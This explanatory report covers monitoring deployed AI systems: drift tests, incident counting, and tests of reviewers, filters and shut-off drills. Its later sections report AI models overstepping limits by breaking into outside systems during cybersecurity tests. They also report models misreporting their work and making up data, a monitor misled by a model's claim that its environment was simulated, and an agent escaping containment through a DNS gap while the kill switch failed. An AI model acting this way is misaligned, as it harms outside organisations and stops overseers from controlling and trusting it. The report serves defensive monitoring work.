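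The team can set thresholds for inputs in the same way. It can delete the lactate result from a growing share of last year's records, score them again, and note the share at which sensitivity falls to 54%. That share can then set the threshold for the daily count of missing results, so that the alarm is tied to how many patients the model misses. This method works only for faults that the team has thought to simulate.

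Banks can also start from what a model's errors would cost them. One measure that du Pisanie and colleagues review is the largest relative change in any group. In the hospital example, this is the 50% change for patients over 80. The bank sets a lower limit on this measure for a model whose errors would cost it more, and can set one level for investigation and a higher one for redevelopment. A limit based only on the bank's losses would ignore the harm to applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

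### The case for statistically valid monitoring

Dolin and colleagues argue that formal tests with known error rates should replace the occasional manual checks that hospitals often rely on. They cite a review that found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA, the US medical device regulator, had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They worry that patients may be harmed before clinicians notice that a tool's performance has declined.

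The paper's procedure begins with a test for any change in the data. If there is one, the hospital tests whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable margin, and then looks for the patients most affected. Many measures of change have no built-in error rate, so the paper explains how to add one with a permutation test. The analyst mixes the old and new records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the groups. After 1,000 repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the one between the actual old and new records.

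The paper argues for this approach over models that keep retraining themselves, because such models need a steady supply of labels, can adapt to random noise, and leave an auditor with no fixed version to examine. The argument for known error rates is convincing, because a hospital that has never calculated its false-alarm rate can't tell whether a month without alarms means the system performed well or the test was too insensitive.

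Separating "any change" from "too large a drop" is also valuable, but it doesn't settle whether the data must show that the drop is too large or that it is tolerable. The paper's performance test assumes the drop is tolerable and raises an alarm only if the data contradict this. Suppose the margin is ten points and sensitivity is measured at 48%. The best estimate is that the alert's sensitivity has fallen by more than the margin, but the p-value is about 19%, so there is no alarm. With less data, the test is even less likely to raise one. A non-inferiority test reverses the assumption, so the model passes only if the data make an excessive drop unlikely. The 54% trigger is a test of this kind, and it is the safer choice when missed harm is worse than an unnecessary investigation.

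A hospital that already has outcome labels shouldn't wait for a drift test before checking performance, because the test can miss changes that affect performance.

Dolin and colleagues acknowledge several practical limits. Because labels are scarce, they suggest having experts label the most informative cases. The tests assume that patients within each period are independent, although patients on one ward may share an infection or a faulty monitor. The tests also need larger samples when the data have many inputs. Gradual declines in small groups remain hard to detect, and the framework does not cover generative AI.

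### AEGIS: eleven assessments of a sepsis model

Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, built a system that turns such thresholds into automatic decisions about a model that its developers regularly retrain. It decides whether to release the new version, and separately whether the version already in use is at risk. The sepsis demonstration used public intensive-care records of 20,336 patients from one hospital. The researchers set aside 4,067 of them as a fixed test set and applied these rules in order:

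| Decision | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version |
| Conditional approval | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or concerns about fairness or explainability |
| Approve | None of the above |
| Separate alarm about the version in use | Drift score above 0.90, sensitivity on new data below 0.65, or a marked drop from its test result |

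The drift score is the share of 34 inputs that fail a KS test with a Bonferroni correction. The 0.65 floor comes from the sensitivity of standard early-warning scores in published reviews, so a model that does worse than the tools it would replace cannot pass. The researchers call all the thresholds illustrative and say a real manufacturer must derive its own from a formal risk analysis.

| Assessment | New data | Sensitivity | Drift score | Decision |
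|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial model | 0.723 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Real patients, same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.000 | Approve each time |
| 6 | Half from another hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital again | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with extreme distortions | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean data | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
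| 10 | 25,000 patients with corrupted data and labels | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The researchers designed assessments 6 to 10 to produce each type of decision, so the results show that the rules work as programmed, but not how well AEGIS would detect an unexpected fault. In assessment 10, sensitivity had fallen sharply but the AUROC was still 0.912, so a rule based on the AUROC alone would have allowed the model's release.

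AEGIS's approval of assessment 8 is troubling because sensitivity was 0.026 below that of the first approved version, a larger drop than the 0.021 that sent assessment 7 to clinical review. The paper mentions a "gold-standard deferral" in the full system that accounts for the difference, but omits it from its main list of rules. A governance committee that read only the list would expect the opposite decision.

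Assessment 7 was also a close call. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the test patients, only 59% of the samples led to the same decision. If sepsis was as common in the test set as in the initial training data, the set had about 360 sepsis cases, which is very few for a tolerance of 1.5 points. The paper recommends non-inferiority tests for smaller samples.

A more realistic experiment compared batches of real patients from the two hospitals, without distorting the data. In batches of 100 patients, every batch from the other hospital had a higher drift score than every batch from the same hospital, but none reached the 0.30 threshold. With 200 patients per batch, 11% of the other hospital's batches reached it, and with 500 all of them did. No false alarms occurred in 100 batches of each size, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

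The average score for the same difference between hospitals rose from 0.15 with 100 patients to 0.54 with 1,000, because larger samples make more of the KS tests significant. A fixed threshold of 0.30 therefore means something different at each batch size, and an organisation that copied it would also have to use the same number of patients per batch. The score also can't detect concept drift or a change in how the inputs vary together.

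The second demonstration of AEGIS, on a model that outlines brain tumours on scans, shows the danger of a moving baseline. AEGIS rejected five versions in a row because each scored below the last approved version, which had scored 0.742 on a scale where 1 is a perfect outline. When the researchers allowed a drop of up to 0.019 from the last approved version, AEGIS approved all five. Each approval lowered the baseline for the next version, so the score fell from 0.742 to 0.698 in steps of no more than 0.019. A tolerance of this kind also needs a comparison with a fixed reference, which the rules for the sepsis model include.

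## Monitoring safety: incidents, near misses and complaints

The AEGIS rules can reject a model for low sensitivity, but they do not measure how many patients it has harmed. An error usually does no harm if somebody catches it in time. The amount of harm therefore depends on how often people use the system, how often it is wrong, how many of its errors nobody catches in time, and how serious the consequences are.

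Suppose the hospital's drug-dose assistant answers 50 of 1,000 questions wrongly each month. Pharmacists check every dose and catch 45 of the errors. Of the five wrong doses that reach patients, one does serious harm. The hospital then drops the pharmacists' check to save time. The assistant's accuracy stays the same, but all 50 wrong doses now reach patients, and about ten do serious harm. If use of the assistant doubles, about 20 doses a month do serious harm, and an accuracy report still shows no change.

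### What to count

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents, by severity | Incidents at each level per 1,000 uses | Includes only harm that somebody noticed |
| Near misses | Errors caught just before harm, per 1,000 uses | Staff may not report events that hurt nobody |
| Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 people affected | People may not know that AI was involved |
| Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeed, and share of all decisions overturned | Many people never appeal |
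| Time to detection | Time from the start of an incident to its discovery | Leaves out incidents that nobody has found |
| Harm by group | Each rate above, for each group | Small numbers |

Every incident count needs a denominator, such as the number of uses, because ten incidents in 1,000 uses is much worse than ten in 100,000. *From model failure to system harm* recommends including this denominator in each AI incident report where possible, along with the product version, the input and output, what the user did next, the severity and the group affected. The hospital should also count incidents at each severity level separately, because a drop in minor incidents could offset a new death in a combined total.

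A hospital also has to decide what counts as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved question. The renamed lactate test left 75 patients without an alert, which could count as one incident or as 75. A hospital that switched from counting patients to counting faults would appear, in this case, to have cut its incidents by 99%. It can avoid this by always reporting both numbers.

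Near misses are more common than serious harm, so they can reveal a trend sooner. With the pharmacists' check in place, the dose assistant produces 45 near misses a month and only one serious incident. But a rise in near misses can mean either that the assistant is making more errors or that pharmacists are catching more of them, so the hospital also needs the total number of wrong answers.

Reports on appeals need to give both the share of appeals that succeed and the share of all rejections that are overturned. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to help reject 10,000 claims, 200 people appeal and 80 win. The success rate is 40%, but only 0.8% of all rejections are overturned. Neither figure shows how many rejections were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and others may not know how. The agency could estimate that number by reviewing a random sample of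 unappealed rejections, as the hospital did for missed sepsis cases. If caseworkers find that 30 of 300 were wrong, then probably about 980 of all 9,800 unappealed rejections were wrong, give or take 330.

Better monitoring can raise the average time to detection, for example by finding a fault that began a year ago. A report should therefore also give the median and longest times, and state how each old fault was found.

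A system that is equally accurate for all groups can still harm some more than others. A nurse might catch a wrong dose because the patient says it is not their usual one. Patients who do not share a language with the nurse lose that protection, and the hospital will see the difference only if it compares actual harm between groups.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A new system may have no serious incidents at all, which is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If each use carries a probability p of a serious event, the probability of none in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

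(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is the rule of three, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero. The rule works for more than 30 cases. After 3,000 uses without a serious event, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. For a sepsis alert that scores 10,000 admissions a month, that rate would mean ten serious events a month.

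The upper limit is higher for smaller groups. If 300 of the 3,000 uses involved children, the rate for children could be as high as 1 in 100. To show that the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 uses without an event, or 30 months of admissions. If the provider replaces the model during that time, the earlier uses provide little evidence about the new version.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that anyone reading a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they followed, and for how long. The formula can account for thoroughness. If staff would notice only half of all serious events, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × 0.5), and 3,000 uses with no reported events rule out only rates above 1 in 500.

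### Why reports miss most of the harm

It may be optimistic to assume that half of harm events are recorded. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own systems had recorded harm events that reviewers had already identified among Medicare patients. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the 154 hospitals had missed 49% of the 266 events, and that it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16%. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm.

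Reporting to outside bodies was worse. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that 15 of the 94 events hospitals had recorded required an external report, and that hospitals had reported only five of those. The situation has improved since the inspector general's 2012 review, which found that hospitals had missed 86% of harm events.

These figures cover all kinds of patient harm. Harm from AI is probably even harder to recognise, because a doctor may not know that a model influenced a colleague's decision. Doctors also tend to report software problems informally. *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians about electronic medical records, found that they preferred to tell colleagues and supervisors rather than use formal channels. The paper suggests adding a reporting button to the record system that attaches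 a screenshot and technical details.

Such a button would probably increase the number of reports even if care became safer. Suppose 20 harmful events occur each month and staff report 25% of them, or five. After the hospital adds the button, staff report 60%, while better training reduces the true number to 15. The committee now sees nine reports a month, although the number of harmful events has fallen by a quarter. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* notes that in other safety-critical fields, incentives and confidential or non-punitive channels can strongly affect recorded incident rates. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on fewer reports can reduce the number of reports without making anyone safer.

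A rise in incident reports may not mean that a system has become more dangerous. One example is the TruDi Navigation System, which guides surgeons during sinus operations. In the system's first three years or so, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries. After the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received at least 100, including at least ten about injured people, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Two patients who had strokes are suing and blame the AI, but the FDA does not determine the cause of such events, according to Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026). More operations, wider publicity or a real fault could each produce more reports. An increase this large calls for an urgent investigation, but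 it does not measure a change in risk. Drug regulators have the same problem, and their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A hospital can estimate its own reporting rate by copying the inspector general's method. Suppose clinicians read a random sample of records and find 20 harmful events, and staff had reported five of them. The reporting rate is about 25%, so a hospital with ten reports a month would estimate about 40 events. With only 20 events in the sample, the rate could plausibly be from 10% to 50%, and the monthly total from 20 to 100. Even this rough estimate can help the hospital tell whether a rise in reports reflects more harm or better reporting.

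### From detection to correction

Suppose the dose assistant recommends ten times the correct dose for a child, and a pharmacist notices before the nurse gives it. The pharmacist's report is the detection step. During triage, a safety officer confirms the error and grades it by the harm it could have caused, which was death. If the officer graded it by actual harm, it would get the lowest priority.

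Next, before anybody knows the cause, the accountable owner contains the problem by blocking all questions about children's doses. The team saves the question, the answer, the model version and the settings. It then searches past answers for the same error and finds 12 more. Two of those reached patients, so the team reclassifies the near miss as an incident.

Cause analysis should cover the model and the people and procedures around it. Suppose a hospital team learns that a provider update made its AI assistant confuse two units of weight, that nobody at the hospital received notice of the update, and that nurses had stopped using the old dose calculator. Fixing only the unit error would leave the hospital vulnerable to errors from the next update.

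The hospital notifies the two families, the provider and, where the law requires it, the regulator. Legal deadlines often expire before an investigation ends. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template therefore allows for initial, follow-up and final reports, in which the writer marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. It also defines the end of an incident as the system's return to normal working. The European Commission's template does not define it, so its "end date" could mean either that or the day the harm stopped.

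The provider fixes the units. The hospital then repeats all 13 questions, adds them to its permanent test set, arranges to receive notice of updates, and checks again a month later. Organisations often fail to complete these steps. HHS OIG found that hospitals investigated few of the harm events they recorded, and that even fewer events led to improvements. The share of incidents with a completed and tested correction is therefore worth reporting alongside the number of incidents.

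### Monitoring guidelines and unsolved problems

Sidhu and colleagues group their guidelines for incident monitoring under five principles.

| Principle | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Continuous | Monitor from launch to retirement, and more closely where risk is higher. Set a target for the average time to detection and decide what happens if incidents exceed it. |
| Calibrated | Set tolerable rates of false alarms and missed incidents. Review alarm thresholds regularly and after major changes. Never suppress alerts about severe harm. |
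| Traceable | Log inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and changes in oversight, in records that reveal tampering. |
| Impact-inclusive | Record how many people an incident affected, how often, for how long and how badly. |
| Privacy-preserving | Collect only the personal data needed, on a lawful basis, and document where they go. |

The guidelines mostly come from existing standards, laws and research, and the paper does not test them in working organisations. It gives no target times, so a hospital still has to work out how quickly it must detect a wrong dose. The authors acknowledge that the principles conflict. A complete log of a patient's conversation with a chatbot helps an investigator but puts privacy at risk. Researchers have shown that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data.

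Setting a tolerable rate of missed incidents is especially hard because an automated monitor cannot count the incidents it fails to detect. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, so an organisation relying only on its dashboards could have missed those incidents.

Other problems are beyond any single organisation's control. Definitions of an incident differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. The public AI Incident Database includes them, while the OECD and the EU's AI Act do not. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. AI also has no standard triage method, so severity ratings are hard to compare between companies.

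The signs of an incident can also be scattered. If an update causes one strange answer at each of 100 hospitals, every hospital may dismiss its own case as a fluke. Only the provider could see the pattern, and only if the hospitals report to it. Sidhu and colleagues leave open how these organisations should share responsibility and how much user data they should collect.

### What to count for agents

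An AI agent can send messages, change files and spend money, so a count of wrong answers leaves out much of the harm it can do. A bank whose agent negotiates repayment plans should also count actions outside the authorised task, such as writing off a debt that the agent was only allowed to reschedule. It should count each time the agent accesses a system it was not meant to use, such as the payroll system, even if it changed nothing there. It should also count false or incomplete reports of work. For example, the agent might report contacting 40 customers when it contacted 31, or fail to mention that a customer's file was missing.

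To count these events, the bank needs a written list of permitted actions and systems, and activity logs that the agent cannot edit. Staff or software can then compare the agent's reports with the logs. The bank should record the number of each type of event per 1,000 tasks. It should count blocked attempts as near misses because the block might fail next time.

Rare behaviour can still produce many incidents. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, its model Claude Mythos 5 did something reckless, dishonest or destructive, such as making up data, and excused it on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. At that rate, an agent would do this about 250 times in a million tasks. Most of the cases came from flawed exercises in which the intended solution was unavailable, so the rate in ordinary work could be very different.

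### Anthropic's test incidents

Four Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests in 2026. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and its September assessment give the dates.

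| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents occurs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its own models escaped a test environment |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing 141,006 test runs and stops its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and the affected organisations |
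| August | It discovers the January incident |

Anthropic took about three months to detect the earliest April incident and about seven months to detect the January one. It began looking because of a competitor's announcement and found three incidents within a day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic first searched only the runs in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, and missed a set of transcripts from other runs that also had access. Staff found these while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that is investigating the incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It was more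 reliable because it looked for evidence of access in all the transcripts, including those from systems that staff thought were sealed.

Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, before the incidents, it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a random sample of 3,000 runs would have had only a 12% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic concluded that checking every internet connection beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

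It also ran the transcripts of these three incidents through monitors that had not been active during the tests.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers that block cyberattacks in released models | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Filter on an agent's actions in the coding tool Claude Code | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
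| After-the-fact monitor that also reads the model's reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% | Flagged it, but only because the model noticed and described the harm |

The classifiers performed best, but testers switch them off because they would also block legitimate cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic built new live monitors after the incidents, and these caught the behaviour reliably, though that is less impressive than catching an unfamiliar problem.

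The 1% figure is the most worrying. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor, also a language model, to classify the activity as allowed. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 50% of actions. An organisation that monitors agents should therefore have at least one monitor that assesses actions without seeing the agent's reasoning.

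Anthropic's first analysis made a similar mistake. In July, the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when there were clearer signs that the system was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the configuration error. If it had closed the case in July, it would have fixed the connection without addressing the models' behaviour.

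The corrections addressed both causes. When a model tries to escape a test environment, live monitors now block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. Partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards must verify that the environment is sealed, state which targets are allowed and confirm that the task can be solved. Reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training exercises as false alarms, so Anthropic also tightened its rules for dismissing them.

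To check the models themselves, it built a simulated version of the failed test. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after concluding, correctly, that the situation was fake, so the test cannot show how often they would do the same to a real system.

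## Monitoring controls: whether the safeguards work

Months after the event, Anthropic replayed the transcripts and learned that one of its monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. An organisation can get the same kind of figure beforehand by giving a safeguard test cases it should catch and recording whether it catches them. Without such tests, the organisation can't tell whether a safeguard has stopped working or has had nothing to catch.

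### Risk indicators and control indicators

A key risk indicator measures the level of risk, and a key control indicator measures whether a safeguard works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) links the two with a rule. If the risk indicator reaches a set level, the control indicator must reach a matching level, and a company that cannot achieve this should pause development or use until it can.

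The hospital's drug-dose assistant shows how to work out the matching level. It gives 50 wrong answers a month, and pharmacists catch 45 of them. Suppose the hospital will accept at most five wrong doses a month reaching patients. Then:

share the pharmacists must catch = 1 − 5 ÷ number of wrong answers

| Wrong answers a month | Share the pharmacists must catch |
|---|---|
| 10 | 50% |
| 50 | 90% |
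| 100 | 95% |
| 250 | 98% |

If tests show that the pharmacists never catch more than 90% of the assistant's wrong answers, the hospital has to restrict the assistant once it gives more than 50 a month.

The hospital needs both indicators because one can hide a change in the other. Suppose an update cuts the wrong answers to 10, and the pharmacists, who now rarely see an error, start to catch only half. Five wrong doses still reach patients, so the harm figures do not change. If the next update brings back 50 wrong answers and the pharmacists still catch only half, 25 will reach patients.

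A control indicator also has to include the cases that bypass the control. If pharmacists check only 60% of the answers and catch 90% of the errors in those, they catch 54% of all errors.

### A test for each control

| Control | What it should do | Metric | Test | Typical silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | Stop wrong outputs before they take effect | Share of known errors caught | Known-wrong cases in a simulated queue | Reviewers approve without reading |
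| Output filter | Block dangerous outputs | Shares of dangerous and of safe outputs blocked | Known-bad and known-good examples | The filter stops running, and zero blocks looks like good news |
| Access limits | Keep the system away from data and actions it does not need | Forbidden attempts that succeed | Forbidden actions tried from the system's own account | A temporary permission stays in place |
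| Logging | Let staff reconstruct any decision | Share of sampled decisions they can reconstruct | Random decisions traced back to inputs and model version | Records still arrive, but with an empty field |
| Change approval | Prevent unreviewed changes | Share of live changes with prior approval | Running version compared with the approved one | Somebody edits a prompt outside the process |
| Fallback procedure | Keep work going without the system | Time to switch, share of cases handled | A shift worked without the system | Staff have forgotten the old method |
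| Shut-off | Stop the system on command | Time from the order to the last output | An unannounced drill | The switch stops one channel and leaves another running |

An output filter should be tested on safe answers as well as dangerous ones, because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous answer. Suppose a filter blocks 190 of 200 dangerous test answers (95%) and 20 of 1,000 safe ones (2%). In a month with 10,000 answers, 20 of them dangerous, it will block about 19 dangerous answers and 200 safe ones. More than nine in ten blocks will be mistakes, and staff will soon ask to have the filter switched off. The hospital can also send a known dangerous answer through the filter every hour, so that if the filter stops running at night, someone notices before the next quarterly test.

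To measure what share of changes were approved, the organisation has to find the changes by comparing the live system with the approved version. If it counts them from the approval register, the share will always be 100%, because people who skip the process don't write in the register. Similarly, a log can look complete when records are missing, so the organisation has to compare it with another source. For example, if a bank's mail server shows that its agent sent 12,400 messages but the agent's log contains only 12,150, the bank can tell that 250 records are missing.

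Two controls in a row usually give less protection than their separate scores suggest. Suppose a filter blocks 900 of 1,000 dangerous answers, and reviewers catch 90% of dangerous answers in their own test. If the two were independent, only 10 would get through. But the answers that get past the filter are likely to be subtle, and if reviewers catch only half of those, 50 will get through. The reviewers' test should therefore use dangerous answers that the filter missed.

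### Why an override rate is ambiguous

Organisations often measure human review by its override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. The figure is easy to collect but can't show whether the review works. Suppose an employer's recruiters check 1,000 AI recommendations on job applications and override 20 of them, or 2%. Very different situations would produce that figure:

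| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent system, careful recruiters | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive recruiters | 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Poor system, recruiters who override the wrong cases | 200 | 0 | 20 | 200 |

A change in the rate is ambiguous too. It might fall from 5% to 2% because the system has improved or because the recruiters have a bigger workload.

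Inattention is a realistic explanation because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in which 457 US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, to about 62%. Half the clinicians also saw explanations of the model's advice, but the biased model still lowered their accuracy by 9.1 points, and the difference between 9.1 and 11.3 could be due to chance.

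Training may not solve the problem either. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. All of them received ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, but half the doctors received recommendations into which the researchers had put errors for three of the cases. Those doctors averaged about 73%, and the others about 85%.

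The second trial is small, and its gap probably overstates the harm from bad advice, because the comparison group received good advice instead of none. The first trial avoids this problem by comparing the clinicians with their own unaided work. Both used written cases, so neither measures how often a tired doctor on a real ward would miss an error. But they do show that an employer cannot assume its recruiters will catch mistakes just because the screen displays reasons or everybody has attended a course, so it has to test them on its own cases.

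### Testing reviewers with known-wrong cases

The most direct test is a simulated queue. The employer takes 1,000 old applications for which a panel has established the right decision, and gives 50 of them a wrong recommendation. Recruiters then work through the queue as usual. If they override 35 of the 50, they catch 70% of errors, give or take 13 percentage points. If they also override 19 of the other 950, they wrongly reject 2% of good recommendations. Both figures matter because a recruiter who rejected every recommendation would catch every error.

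The employer can also use the catch rate to estimate how many errors the system makes in live use. Suppose that recruiters correctly override 14 recommendations in a normal month. If they catch 70% of errors, the system made about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, and six got through. Because the catch rate could be anywhere from 57% to 83%, the true number of errors could be from about 17 to 25, even ignoring chance variation in the 14. The estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, so the employer should copy them from its own past mistakes. Mistakes that somebody has already found were probably easier to spot, so more errors may have got through than estimated.

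If half the recommendations in the queue are wrong, recruiters will quickly become suspicious and catch more errors than they would in their normal work. A realistic mix takes more effort, since reviewing the queue of 1,000 applications at three minutes each takes 50 hours, but ten recruiters could spread that over a few months.

With ten recruiters, each would see only five wrong recommendations, too few to judge anyone individually. A recruiter who catches 70% of errors in the long run has a one-in-six chance of catching all five, and about the same chance of catching two or fewer. Ranking recruiters on these results would mostly reward luck and would encourage them to warn each other about the planted cases. The employer should tell them that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. If it plants cases in the live queue to make them harder to recognise, it has to ensure that no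 decision on a planted case reaches a real applicant.

Other measures help explain a poor result.

**Review time.** If an application takes two minutes to read and the median review takes eight seconds, at least half of reviews are too short for the recruiter to have read it. A long review doesn't show that the recruiter read the application, because they may have left the page open while doing something else. The most useful figure is the share of reviews shorter than the minimum time a careful person would need to read the application.

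**Agreement between reviewers.** Two recruiters can independently review the same 200 applications. If each accepts 190 and overrides 10, and they agree on 182, their agreement is 91%, which sounds high. But they would agree on about 181 by chance, because both accept nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.910 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095, or about 0.05, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The recruiters have only one override in common. A high kappa does not prove good judgement, since both recruiters may be making the same mistakes as the AI. The employer can check this by hiding the AI's recommendation from one recruiter.

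**Overrides later proved right.** Suppose nurses at the hospital dismiss 40 sepsis alerts, and 36 of those patients never develop sepsis. The nurses were right 90% of the time. That is only 20 percentage points better than chance, because 70% of the alerts are false and a nurse who dismissed alerts at random would be right 70% of the time. The hospital should read the other four patients' records first, because the software flagged them correctly and the nurses overruled it.

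### Shut-off and fallback drills

A shut-off drill should time detection, decision and stopping separately, because one slow step can delay the shutdown however fast the others are. The hospital could run one without warning on a Sunday night, when the person with the password may be asleep. Somebody reports a fake fault, and an observer notes when staff recognise it, when somebody orders the stop, and when the last message arrives on a nurse's phone. The observer should watch the phones as well as the dashboard, because closing the dashboard may not stop the text messages. For an agent, the drill should also check actions already under way, such as emails scheduled but not sent.

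Stopping the sepsis alert also puts patients at risk. About 17 patients a day develop sepsis, and the alert normally flags ten of them. With no fallback, a day's shutdown would leave those ten without an alert. The nurses' old checklist catches 40% of cases, or about seven a day, so the hospital would miss only about three more patients than usual, provided nurses still know how to use it. In a drill, one ward works a shift with the checklist while the software keeps scoring patients but hides its alerts from the nurses. A doctor who can see the scores steps in if the nurses miss somebody. The hospital records how long the switch took, how many patients the nurses screened, and how many of the hidden alerts the checklist also caught. If the checklist needs a lactate result from the same data feed as the software, both could fail at once.

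### OpenAI's failed shutdown and the system that replaced it

One unusually well-documented safeguard failure occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it described its new monitoring. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If a critical security boundary has probably failed, the system pages staff. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity.

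The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It also closed a gap in coverage, because OpenAI had not previously monitored every training run in which models could use tools.

The next test of these controls was a real incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

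The monitor worked, so a report on its performance alone would have shown a success, even though the agent kept running for hours. The delay also suggests that the manual backup failed, because under the August rule staff should have paused the run within half an hour unless they could show that the alarm was false.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), OpenAI's safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, but monitoring detected it. Because OpenAI had stated its assumptions, it could tell which part of the argument no longer held, and it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models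 until 1 October. A week after the incident, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it acknowledged that such documents cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

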